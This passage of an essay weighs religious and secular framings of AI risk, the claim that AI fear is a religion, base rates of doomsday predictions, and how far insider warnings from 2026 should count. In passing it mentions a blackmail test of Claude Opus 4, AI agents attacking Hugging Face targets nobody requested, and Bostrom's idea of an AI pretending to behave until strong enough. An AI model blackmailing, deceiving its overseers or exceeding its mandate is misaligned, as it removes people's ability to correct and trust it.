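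The reply is more convincing about jobs and medicine than about loss of control. A system could do great damage from inside one laboratory, long before most businesses had adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that safety needs a separate argument. They argue that people can control AI even if its goals are wrong, and say that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The later attack on Hugging Face suggests that control is harder in practice than they thought, though the attack was far from a takeover.

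### Religious words in secular warnings

Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon", meaning that people are building something they may be unable to control. The engineering argument doesn't depend on malice, so the word "demon" may mislead listeners into looking for an evil machine. The image of summoning is more useful, because a person who summons a demon has chosen to do so and could have stopped.

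Calling a machine a "god" usually exaggerates what it could do. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi describe a 1990s science-fiction dream in which machines would casually eliminate humanity or humans would "become as gods" with superhuman servants. They think it is a scandal that this dream still shapes debate. They mock the dream, but they also identify a real gap in some arguments, which overlook that an AI far better than any human scientist could still have to wait for factories, experiments and permits.

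A *New York Times* headline in 2025 called Yudkowsky "A.I.'s Prophet of Doom". Prophets traditionally speak from revelation, so calling him one encourages readers to revere or ridicule him without examining his reasons. Häggström uses "AI apocalypse" for an event that might kill him before he turns 65, without implying that a transformed world would follow. Such words don't show that a belief is religious, and they don't make a forecast more probable.

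### Religious and secular frames compared

The table applies Entman's four functions to two religious frames and three secular ones.

| Frame | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic: human dignity | People treat one another as costs or data | Faith in efficiency and technology; power in few hands | Every person has a God-given worth | Human responsibility and legal accountability |
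| Evangelical: the image of God | People hand their God-given authority to machines | Human sin | Only humans may hold dominion | Human review of lethal force; no AI government |
| Secular: the long future | Humanity loses its future | Power has outgrown wisdom | People today owe protection to future generations | Foresight and global coordination |
| Secular: present harm | AI worsens discrimination and inequality | Social prejudice and corporate power | Burdens fall unjustly on disadvantaged people | Audits, bans on some uses, workers' rights |
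| Secular: normal technology | Accidents, misuse and inequality | How people and institutions use AI | People remain responsible for their tools | Resilience and gradual reform |

Religious and secular proposals are most alike in keeping important decisions in human hands. The Vatican wants this because it believes only people can bear moral responsibility, and the evangelicals of 2019 want it because they believe God gave dominion to humanity alone. Secular writers who disagree with each other about superintelligence support a similar rule. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor joined three members of the AI Futures Project in opposing autonomous AI control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons and government decision-making. They oppose this because nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as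 people want.

The same writers support independent audits, more transparency from developers and protection for whistleblowers. These proposals fit with the Vatican's demand for accountability and the ethics community's distrust of companies. An audit can uncover a dangerous AI system as well as a biased hiring tool, so supporters of audits don't have to agree on which is the greater threat. A delay until 2040 is much more divisive, because it would be a serious mistake if superintelligence were not coming.

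Even the agreement on human control may be temporary. The members of the AI Futures Project say it might make sense to hand important decisions to AI after rigorous proof that it is safe. If engineers produced such a proof, some secular writers might be ready to give up human control, but the evangelicals and the Vatican would still object, because their reasons do not depend on how well AI works.

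## The argument that fear of AI is a religion

Thiel attacks AI safety campaigners from a Christian standpoint. Other critics say the campaigners have a religion of their own, even though most LessWrong users who answer the forum's surveys hold no religious beliefs. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Although AI safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote the same day that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" were responsible for their followers' violence, according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). He had complained of an AI-risk "cult" as early as 2023, according to The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!*.

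Critics who call fear of AI a religion may mean different things. Some claim that ideas about AI descend from Christian ones. Others claim that the fear follows a religious plot of prophecy, crisis and salvation. Still others claim that people who share the fear form communities with leaders and rituals. A person could accept any one of these claims and reject the rest, and none of them is about what AI systems will do.

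### Descent from Christian ideas

The religion scholar Robert Geraci argues in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI* that AI and robotics researchers created a new religious movement, which he calls Apocalyptic AI, by combining the Jewish and Christian expectation of a new and better world with technologies from science fiction. In a 2008 article that SSRC quotes, his examples were the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who both imagined that intelligent machines would bring about a paradise. His theory was therefore about hope for AI before other writers applied it to fear.

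In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, the historian Thomas Moynihan finds older parallels to these debates in Christian thought. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest, believed that technological civilisation was building a planetary "brain" that would push the old humanity aside. Late medieval theologians worried about a God with unlimited power. They distinguished the orderly way God has chosen to act from everything he could do, and Moynihan compares this to the distinction between a superintelligence that shares human interests and one that does not.

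The medieval parallel is weak evidence that ideas about AI descend from theology. Anyone who thinks about a being of unlimited power will probably run into the same puzzles, whether or not they have read the theologians. Deliberate borrowing would be stronger evidence, and some people did borrow. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, had already written a book called *Religion Without Revelation*. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel described a future in which merging with technology would fulfil "most of the promises of religions". Both men were expressing hopes. Among those who expressed fears, Wiener borrowed the golem, but he got his argument about badly chosen goals from thinking about how machines work.

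Moynihan also describes a dispute between two German philosophers over whether such borrowing matters. Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern belief in progress was a disguised version of the Christian belief about the end of history, so people had no right to call it rational. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people came to believe in progress because the apocalypse repeatedly failed to arrive, which let them see history as their own work. In his view, they went wrong only later, when they expected progress to reveal the purpose of history, which Christianity had taught them to ask about.

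Blumenberg's distinction is useful for sorting questions about AI. Whether a machine could escape its operators' control is an ordinary question, which would make sense to someone who had never heard of Christianity. Whether AI will bring history to a perfect final state is much more like a question inherited from Christianity. Moynihan thinks some people who worry about AI do hope for such a state and that this hope could lead them to act rashly, but he still thinks the risks are real.

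### Prophecy, crisis and salvation

Under Geraci's strict definition, apocalyptic believers divide the world into good and evil, feel alienated because evil is winning, and expect a transformed world without evil. A Hollywood film in which everything blows up is therefore "eschatological" (concerned with the end of things) but not apocalyptic. The same is true of the belief that AI will kill everyone and nothing good will follow. Moynihan similarly distinguishes an apocalypse, in which the moral order of the universe triumphs, from extinction, which leaves nobody to care about right and wrong.

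Some people do hold the complete set of beliefs. In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote that the singularity was a good thing and that people should help make it happen. According to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, the fear grew out of such hopes. As powerful AI came to look closer, the article says, some who had expected paradise from it began to worry that it would kill them first. Someone who believes that superintelligence will bring either death or immortality fits Geraci's pattern fairly well, but someone who only wants to avoid being killed does not.

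In the SSRC essay, Ruby Thelot uses a looser pattern with six stages: a corrupt present, a prophecy, a time of troubles, a threat to survival, a rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, people have imperfect bodies and minds, and prophets announce that AI will free them. Mass unemployment follows, and then a superintelligence that does not share human values threatens everyone. Technologists avert the disaster by solving alignment, and people live on as digital minds.

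This plot combines the beliefs of people who disagree. The prophecy of freedom comes from enthusiasts and the threat to survival mostly from their opponents, so it is unclear how many people believe the whole story. The pattern also fits many warnings that turn out to be right. For example, a man has chest pains, his doctor predicts a heart attack, a surgeon saves him with a dangerous operation, and he ends up healthier than before. Asteroids do sometimes hit the Earth, and Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting one at the last second.

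### Communities, leaders and rituals

In a 2018 lecture the anthropologist Beth Singler compared a group that showed "existential hope" with one that showed "existential despair". The hopeful group was about 60 people at a transhumanist conference in Britain, most of them young white men studying philosophy or science. One speaker wanted to redesign human beings to be happier from birth, and the participants spoke of Earth as disposable. Singler suggested to the organisers that their search for the ultimate basis of goodness sounded rather like talk about God, and they strongly denied it.

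Her example of despair came from LessWrong. In 2010 a user called Roko imagined a future superintelligence devoted to human welfare that wanted to exist as soon as possible. It might punish anyone who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it, perhaps by tormenting a simulated copy of that person. Because reading the idea was supposed to put people in danger, it became known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical creature that kills with a look. Other users compared it to Pascal's wager (the argument that believing in God is the safer bet) and to what they had heard about hell in Sunday school. Yudkowsky said the post had psychologically harmed some readers, and he banned the subject.

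Singler also compared effective altruists' pledge to give away at least 10% of their income to a religious tithe. The comparison is partly fair, but the pledge does not mention AI, and many who take it give to charities that fight malaria. The basilisk shows that self-described rationalists could badly frighten themselves, but it was one user's idea, and the forum's founder suppressed it instead of preaching it. Singler was studying what such stories reveal about the present, and two small groups cannot show what everyone who worries about AI is like.

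The programmer Maciej Cegłowski had been much ruder in a 2016 talk in Zagreb, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He called the belief in superintelligence "Religion 2.0" and said that atheists had found a way to imagine building a God. This God would be all-powerful and all-knowing, but it would be the Devil if the programmers made a mistake. He said believers feel that they must act at once and that they need money. Cegłowski thought the belief was also bad for people's character, because it persuaded rich men that they were Batman. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarised the talk almost ten years later.

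Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, told Religion News Service that people who want to stop AI and people who want to speed it up are like "sects or denominations". Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, described parties in the San Francisco area where half the guests believe the other half are driving humanity to extinction. The guests would not disagree so deeply if they all obeyed one prophet.

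### TESCREAL

The best-known recent version of the argument comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements and beliefs:

- Transhumanism: the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of their bodies, minds and lifespans.
- Extropianism: a 1990s movement whose members discussed mind uploading and life on other planets.
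- Singularitarianism: the belief that superhuman AI is coming and that people should help to bring it about.
- Cosmism: the hope that humans will merge with technology and spread through space.
- Rationalism and effective altruism: the two movements from which much of the AI safety community grew.
- Longtermism: the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do. Their main historical claim is that the movement to build AGI inherited racist and ableist attitudes from eugenicists, who tried to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They make this claim in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, and add that the movement's members use the language of "safety" to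 avoid accountability.

Torres also calls TESCREAL a "secular religion". They grew up as an evangelical, lost that faith and found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". They now describe themself as an apostate from the movement. They compare the singularity to the Rapture, in which Christ takes believers up to heaven, and they compare cryonics, the freezing of corpses for later revival, to resurrection.

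Eugenics is linked to the idea of a secular religion. In The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), the religion scholar Suzanne van Geuns points out that Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", hoped in 1904 that eugenics would become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". He meant that science should take over religion's authority in politics and family life. Van Geuns thinks Torres is wrong to use "secular religion" as an accusation. She calls the phrase "not a gotcha but a guidepost" that points scholars to where people are placing their hopes for a better age.

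Seth Lazar, a philosopher of machine intelligence, objects that the TESCREAL story is highly polemical and ignores other strands in the history of AI. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan makes a more detailed case against it, while accepting that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share some unusual assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique and that intelligent life should spread to the stars. Brennan argues that Republicans and Democrats would also seem alike to a medieval peasant, since both believe in elections and free speech. Knowing about these shared beliefs would help the peasant follow American politics, but not judge which party was right about taxes. Brennan adds that many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

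Torres's own forecast suggests that comparing fear of AI to religion does little to settle how dangerous AI is. They told Religion News Service that any attempt to realise the TESCREAL utopia would end in human extinction, and that even the best outcome of the race to AGI would eliminate the species. Torres therefore shares Yudkowsky's fear of extinction but rejects most of his philosophy.

### What counts as a religion

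Most people can recognize clear examples of religion, but Harrison (2006), in *The Pragmatics of Defining Religion in a Multi-cultural World*, notes widespread disagreement about what the word means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion*, European Christians broadened the concept as their empires expanded and they tried to classify the cultures they met.

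One approach defines religion by what people believe, as the anthropologist Edward Burnett Tylor did in 1871 when he called it "belief in spiritual beings". By that definition, fear of AI is not a religion, because a superintelligence would be a program running on chips. Even a superintelligence could make mistakes or lose its electricity, although Cegłowski called the imagined machine "functionally identical with God". The engineer Anthony Levandowski has come much closer to founding a religion. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* reports that he closed his AI church in 2021, then revived it in 2023 to worship "things that can see everything, be everywhere, know everything".

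Another approach is to look at what religion does for people. McCutcheon contrasts Tylor's stress on private belief with the sociologist Émile Durkheim's emphasis on public ritual and institutions. Imagine a woman in Berkeley who attends weekly rationalist meetings, gives a tenth of her income to AI safety and met all her friends through the movement. Durkheim might well have recognised her way of life as religious. By this standard, an engineer in Leeds who read the same papers and reached the same estimate of the danger, but took no part in the movement, would not count as religious.

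If a religion is anything that gives people meaning, purpose and hope, the label fits more people but is a weaker criticism, since it would also cover nationalism and supporting a football club. Brennan replies to Torres that atheists have openly looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that if working together for a better world is a religion, "I'm all for religion". Critics sometimes use this broad definition to show that the AI safety community is religious, then rely on the narrow one to suggest that its members believe in something imaginary, which doesn't follow from the broad definition.

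### From resemblance to falsehood

Written out, the argument against the warnings usually runs like this:

1. Fear of AI resembles religious prophecies of doom.
2. Those prophecies are false.
3. So the fear of AI is false too.

The conclusion does not follow, even if both premises are true. A real banknote resembles a forged one in nearly every respect, so a cashier has to check the features that distinguish them. Thelot makes roughly this inference from resemblance when writing that the similarities show AI warnings to be "of less concern in the making of policy". Thelot explains how a superintelligence might escape control but does not say which step is wrong.

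Judging a belief false merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Georges Lemaître, for example, was a Catholic priest when he proposed in 1931 that the universe had expanded from a single "primeval atom", and some physicists disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. The astronomer Fred Hoyle preferred a universe without a beginning. Most physicists came round to Lemaître's view after radio astronomers in the 1960s found faint radiation left over from the early universe, which was evidence for the theory regardless of his priesthood or its resemblance to Genesis.

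The origin of a belief does matter when it is the only evidence a person has. If a man says a bridge will collapse because he dreamed it, his dream is not evidence about the bridge either way, and an engineer who inspected it might still find a crack. Similarly, proof that people fear AI only because they miss religion would make their fear worthless as evidence, but it would leave the engineering argument about training and goals unanswered.

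Cegłowski argued against fear of AI in two ways, which he called the inside and outside views. Suppose visitors in robes come to the door and say a UFO will arrive in two years. A householder who takes the inside view listens to their reasons and might even find them irrefutable. On the outside view, the householder turns them away because they live in a remote compound and speak in unison.

On the substance, Cegłowski argued that intelligence does not guarantee power or ambition. His examples were that Stephen Hawking could not have persuaded a cat to get into a carrier, and that his own most brilliant roommate did nothing but play video games. Both are legitimate objections, but the one about the cat no longer holds up well. It relies on the assumption that an AI on a server would have to persuade people to do things for it, whereas AI agents now act on computer systems directly, as those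 that attacked Hugging Face did.

Cegłowski's outside view is sensible advice for people who know they are easily persuaded, but it is most useful when nobody can check the claim. In 2016 he thought AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". That is no longer true, as the blackmail test of Claude Opus 4 illustrates. Such a test can't show that a takeover is coming, but it can support or weaken parts of the argument that one is.

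Cegłowski opened his talk with the first atomic bomb test, which is a better example than the UFO. Before the test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. This fear closely resembled the prophecy in the Second Letter of Peter that the heavens will pass away in fire. The physicists calculated the nuclear reactions and found a satisfactory margin of safety.

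### Doomsday predictions that failed

A better argument appeals to the record of past predictions. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the end of the world, and none of the predictions has come true. This argument avoids the genetic fallacy, because a record of failure is evidence about the next prediction of the same kind.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a simple way to turn such a record into a probability. Suppose that predictions of a certain kind have some unknown chance of coming true, and that before seeing any results one treats every chance from 0 to 100% as equally likely. If *s* out of *n* predictions have come true, the probability that the next one will is

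(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The extra numbers have the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. They keep the answer from being zero just because something has not happened yet.

In an invented example, if none of 200 religious prophecies came true, the rule gives 1/202, or about 0.5%. If specialists issued 10 warnings about dangerous technologies and 4 proved right, it gives 5/12, or about 42%. A critic who groups AI warnings with the prophecies will therefore consider them about 80 times less likely to be right than someone who groups them with the specialists' warnings. Combining the two records gives 5/212, or about 2.4%. Finding another 800 failed prophecies would lower the first figure to about 0.1%, although they provide no information about AI.

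The estimate depends almost entirely on the choice of comparison, which statisticians call the reference class. AI warnings resemble prophecies in their urgency and the scale of what they predict, but they also resemble specialist warnings, because some come from people who build the systems and give reasons that others can test. The comparison with specialist warnings is imperfect too, since most of those concern disasters that people survive. Laplace applied his rule to the chance that the sun would rise tomorrow, and he added that someone who understood the solar system would have much better grounds for confidence than a count of past sunrises. Knowledge of how AI systems behave should likewise change the estimate, whether up or down.

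Failed predictions are also hard to count, because a warning can help prevent the harm it predicts. In the 1970s chemists warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to phase the gases out, and the worst did not happen. A careless list of failed prophecies could include this warning, although it was correct and useful.

A record of failed prophecies is also a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction. Imagine 1,000 planets, each with one prophet of extinction, and 300 of the prophets are right. Historians on the other 700 planets will all report that such prophecies have always failed. They would report the same if all 1,000 prophets had been wrong, so they can't tell from their record which situation they are in.

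This removes one reason for thinking extinction unlikely, but it isn't evidence that extinction is likely. It also doesn't help defend most of the prophecies on Thelot's list, because people would have noticed if Christ had returned on the date a preacher announced. People would also notice an AI takeover of the kind Christiano describes, if they survived it. That they haven't seen one so far is some evidence against it, but not much, because AI agents capable of causing serious trouble are very new.

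### Climate warnings and AI optimism

Moynihan notes that opponents of climate policy also call climate scientists religious fanatics. Thelot's six stages easily fit climate change: industry has polluted the world, scientists warn of disaster, floods and fires follow, civilisation is in danger, people turn to clean energy, and the planet recovers. Some activists surely find meaning and friends in the movement too. None of this affects whether carbon dioxide traps heat. Researchers compared 17 early projections of global warming with the temperatures later measured and found that ten were consistent with them. Rejecting the projections because they sounded like the Book of Revelation would have been a serious mistake.

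Nothing measures AI risk the way a thermometer measures warming, and this is a fair reason to trust AI warnings less. Climate scientists mostly extend a trend they have already measured, and few of them predict extinction. In 2014 Bostrom warned that an AI system might behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending. Current models can recognise tests, which is one part of what such a system would need. But hiding a plan takes much more than recognising a test, and forecasts of takeover require several further steps that nobody has observed.

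Optimism about AI looks at least as religious as fear of it. Van Geuns notes that Andreessen repeats "we believe" like a creed in his 2023 manifesto, that Altman has announced a new "intelligence age", and that Amodei says AI will take humanity where it was already going, only "more quickly". The optimists expect a transformed world, which puts them closer to apocalyptic belief, as Geraci defines it, than many of the people they call a cult. If resembling a religion were a reason to doubt a view, it would be a stronger reason to doubt Andreessen's hopes than Yudkowsky's fears.

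The argument from experience is also stronger against the optimists in one respect. People have promised many paradises, and they could have recorded any that arrived. But optimists can choose more favorable comparisons, such as vaccines and electricity, whose early supporters were largely right.

Someone who thinks AI is a normal technology can apply the test to both sides without being inconsistent, and conclude that neither doom nor paradise is coming. That forecast also needs evidence, because people who dismiss new technologies have a poor record too. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected to get power from atoms was talking "moonshine", and twelve years later the United States tested an atomic bomb.

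## When a speaker's background counts for or against a warning

A warning can be right no matter who gives it, but most people can't inspect an AI laboratory themselves, so they have to consider who is speaking when they decide whether to believe it. In September 2026, three insiders gave warnings within a week, and listeners disagreed sharply about whether to believe them.

### The warnings of September 2026

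On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and worked on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate but not fake, and said that researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

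Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. His estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone got most of the attention. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

That weekend their chief executive joined in with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for improving AI models more slowly. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

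He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic. He also wanted AI companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and he wanted democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He did not ask anyone to stop training models.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubted that anyone could read the essay neutrally. People who think Amodei is the good AI executive will see responsible leadership in it, and people who think he is a huckster will see more salesmanship.

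### Arguments and testimony

A listener can check the reasons in an argument without knowing who wrote it, but testimony requires trusting the speaker. Amodei's essay contains both. The evaluation group METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and published its findings, so a reader can check what Amodei wrote about it. His account of how much AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic is closer to testimony, because few outsiders can observe that research.

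One way to tell them apart is to imagine the text without its author's name. Amodei's reasoning about swarms of agents would be almost as valuable, while Hubinger's figure of 10% would lose nearly all its value, because it was a personal estimate that is interesting for who made it.

The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton used this kind of distinction to explain when it is fair to attack the person making an argument, which logicians call *ad hominem*. In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, Walton (2010) argued that such attacks are often reasonable, though textbooks often treat them as fallacies. For example, a lawyer may fairly question a witness's honesty when the evidence depends on it. Walton suggested that listeners ask whether evidence supports the accusation, whether character matters to the discussion, and whether the critic concludes that the speaker deserves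 less trust or that the claim is false.

In one of Walton's examples, a parent tells a child not to smoke because it is unhealthy, and the child replies, "You smoke yourself." The child can reasonably doubt that the parent is sincere, but he would be wrong to conclude that the argument is worthless, since the parent may have good medical evidence. The parent could also explain the inconsistency by saying that she has tried to quit but nicotine is addictive.

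AI executives who call AI dangerous while building it are in the parent's position. Amodei says that abstaining would deprive humanity of the benefits or hand the technology to authoritarian powers. A reader may find this a poor excuse, but it would be a mistake to infer from his conduct that AI is safe.

Critics also need to check that the inconsistency is real. Walton cites a hunter who is accused of barbarity and responds by asking why his accuser eats meat. The nineteenth-century logician Augustus De Morgan answered that the comparison would work only for someone who became a butcher for amusement. Similarly, a campaigner against superintelligence who uses a chatbot to draft leaflets is not doing what she condemns.

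### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

A listener who has to rely on testimony needs some way to choose between experts who disagree. The American philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could do this without first becoming an expert. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, listed five kinds of evidence:

1. **The experts' arguments.** A novice often can't judge the technical premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does. Goldman warned that skilled debaters can seem better informed than they are.
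2. **Agreement from other experts.**
3. **Other experts' opinion of the two,** including degrees and other credentials.
4. **Interests and biases.**
5. **Track records.** Goldman thought these might be the best evidence of all, because a claim that only specialists can assess today may be one that anybody can check later. Few people can work out whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know.

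The date in Amodei's forecast about the internet will pass by September 2027, but he wrote only that a swarm "could" do what he described, so it would not prove him wrong if none did. Nobody would survive to confirm a forecast of extinction, so listeners have to judge anyone who makes one by their record on smaller questions.

### How far a warning should move a listener

Goldman's tests show what to look at but not how much difference it should make. Probability theory supplies a rule. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, and the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not. The rule is:

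odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that some danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 9. The listener then hears a warning from an eager speaker, who would give it with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.6 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.33, so the new odds are 4 to 27, a probability of about 13%.

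A reluctant speaker would give the warning with probability 0.3 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it were not. The ratio is 6, so the odds become 2 to 3 and the probability of danger rises from 10% to 40%. The reluctant speaker is less likely to give the warning in either case, but the warning is much stronger evidence. All these numbers are invented.

| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a warning | Probability after silence |
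|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 13% | 5% |
| Reluctant | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 40% | 8% |
| Warns regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 10% | 10% |

A motive to warn makes a warning weaker evidence, because it raises the chance that the speaker would give it even if there were no danger. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast is weaker evidence of a fire for the same reason. If the speaker is equally likely to warn whether or not the danger is real, the warning isn't evidence either way. It would count against the danger only if the speaker were less likely to warn when the danger was real, and greed or vanity hardly ever has that effect.

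A listener should be more reassured when someone eager to warn about AI says nothing than when someone reluctant to warn says nothing. For example, it would be notable if people who profit from raising alarm stopped doing so.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for any real speaker, so the rule can't give a precise answer about Amodei or anyone else. It is still useful because it requires estimating both how likely the warning would be if there were a danger and how likely it would be if there were none. People who accuse a speaker of hype usually consider only the second.

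### Warnings that come from the same source

If two reluctant speakers reached their views independently, the listener could apply the ratio twice. The odds would rise from 1:9 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. If the second speaker only repeats the first, the probability should stay at 40%.

Goldman proved this with the same rule. Call the speakers X and Y, and write P(Y | X, real) for the probability that Y warns if X has warned and the danger is real. The likelihood ratio for both warnings together is:

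P(X | real) / P(X | not real) × P(Y | X, real) / P(Y | X, not real)

If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y repeats X's view only 40% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether or not X is right. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers. However many followers the guru has, their agreement gives an outsider no extra reason to believe the guru.

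Someone who agrees with a warning after hearing another person's reasons still adds evidence if they looked for mistakes the other person missed and had some chance of finding them. Hubinger's agreement with Coxon is probably of this kind, since Hubinger's job is to study alignment. But the two worked for the same company and presumably saw much of the same evidence, so they aren't fully independent witnesses.

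Large numbers of signatures call for particular care. Gina Christian (2026) reports in *Experts*, an article for the Catholic agency OSV News, that by 23 September close to 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. Just twenty independent speakers of the eager kind would raise a probability of 10% to about 97%. But the 1,400 signatures can't be counted as independent, because the employees read the same papers and talk to one another. The statement is also a proposal, which people can support while holding very different views of how large the danger is.

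### Money

Goldman's evidence on financial interests comes from medicine, where a 1999 study compared published reports on new cancer drugs. It found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The researchers needn't have lied, because interests can also distort sincere opinions.

Funding from drug companies was associated with favorable assessments of their drugs. AI executives, however, are warning about their own product, so critics who attribute the warnings to financial motives have to explain how raising alarm could be profitable.

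Gavin Merrifield, of Christians in Science, suggested that the warnings help AI companies with investors. He told Evangelicals Now that the companies had launched a "'caution' bandwagon" just as their investments and proposed share prices looked shaky. The timing fits his explanation, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, but it also fits Amodei's own, because the Hugging Face attack had taken place in July. Share prices can't explain why Amodei was already working on AI risks in 2016, before Anthropic existed, as he recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

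Merrifield added that people outside the companies had been calling for caution for many years. He meant this as a criticism of the latecomers, but it also limits how far his suspicion counts against the warnings. Someone who ignored every warning from an AI company would still have to address the earlier ones from people who had no financial stake in the companies.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna offer a more general theory in their book *The AI Con*. In passages quoted in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, they call the supposed danger "a splashy way to hype their power", used by people who want investment in their companies or money for their research centres. Fear can help sell AI. In a Super Bowl commercial for Amazon's Alexa+, the actor Chris Hemsworth imagines the assistant killing him in several ways.

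Unlike Amazon, though, Hubinger was not joking. A claim that AI is immensely powerful might attract investors, but it is hard to see why they would like to hear that the company has no plan for controlling it. Bender and Hanna accept that some people who sign public warnings are genuinely concerned, so their theory gives listeners a reason to discount only some speakers. It fits Elon Musk, whom they name, much better than it fits Coxon, who has left the industry.

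Many people dislike the executives. Russell Moore, who once led the Southern Baptists' policy commission, answers them in the title of his Christianity Today article, *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth* (2026). He asks why no one cares that the heads of the most influential AI companies agree their systems are almost beyond human control. Under the rule about odds, a speaker's honesty matters but likeability does not, since a rude doctor can still diagnose cancer correctly. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, but does not extend that trust to Musk or Sam Altman.

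The economist Bruce Yandle proposed the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory in 1983 to explain how sincere and selfish motives combine to win support for some regulations. In the American South, Baptists wanted laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers wanted the same laws because legal shops would have to close. Marc Andreessen applied the theory to AI in a June 2023 essay. His Baptists are people who truly believe that AI threatens humanity, and his bootleggers are executives who would profit from rules that keep out new companies and freely available software.

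Karpf, whose politics are different, reached a similar conclusion. He thinks Amodei's concern is real but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. Karpf asked who would pay the outside evaluators. He argued that if they earned a fifth of what their neighbours at Anthropic earned, they would soon apply for jobs there, and if investors in Anthropic paid them well, they would hardly be independent. He compared the arrangement to the one between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, before Enron collapsed. He argued that bank supervisors can do their work because the government requires banks to admit them.

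This is a good objection to the remedy. Amodei wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so he gave up little by supporting it. His interest has less bearing on whether AI is dangerous. Yandle's theory has the same limit, since it explains why a law passes and who gains from it, but not whether the harm is real. Alcohol damaged people's livers even though bootleggers profited from Sunday closing laws.

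Actions that cost a company money are better evidence of sincerity than essays. In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. That weakens the suspicion that the September warning was insincere, though six weeks is a small sacrifice for a company that expects to lead its industry.

### Membership of a movement

In *The cult of AI armageddon*, the philosopher Kathleen Stock (2026) described a growing suspicion that the whole worry about AI systems with the wrong goals is a "psyop", or deliberate psychological manipulation. She traced this suspicion to effective altruism and pointed to the movement's links with the leading AI companies. She argued that effective altruists follow a broadly utilitarian code that permits an occasional lie for the greater good, and that they may count a boost to their own fortunes as part of that good.

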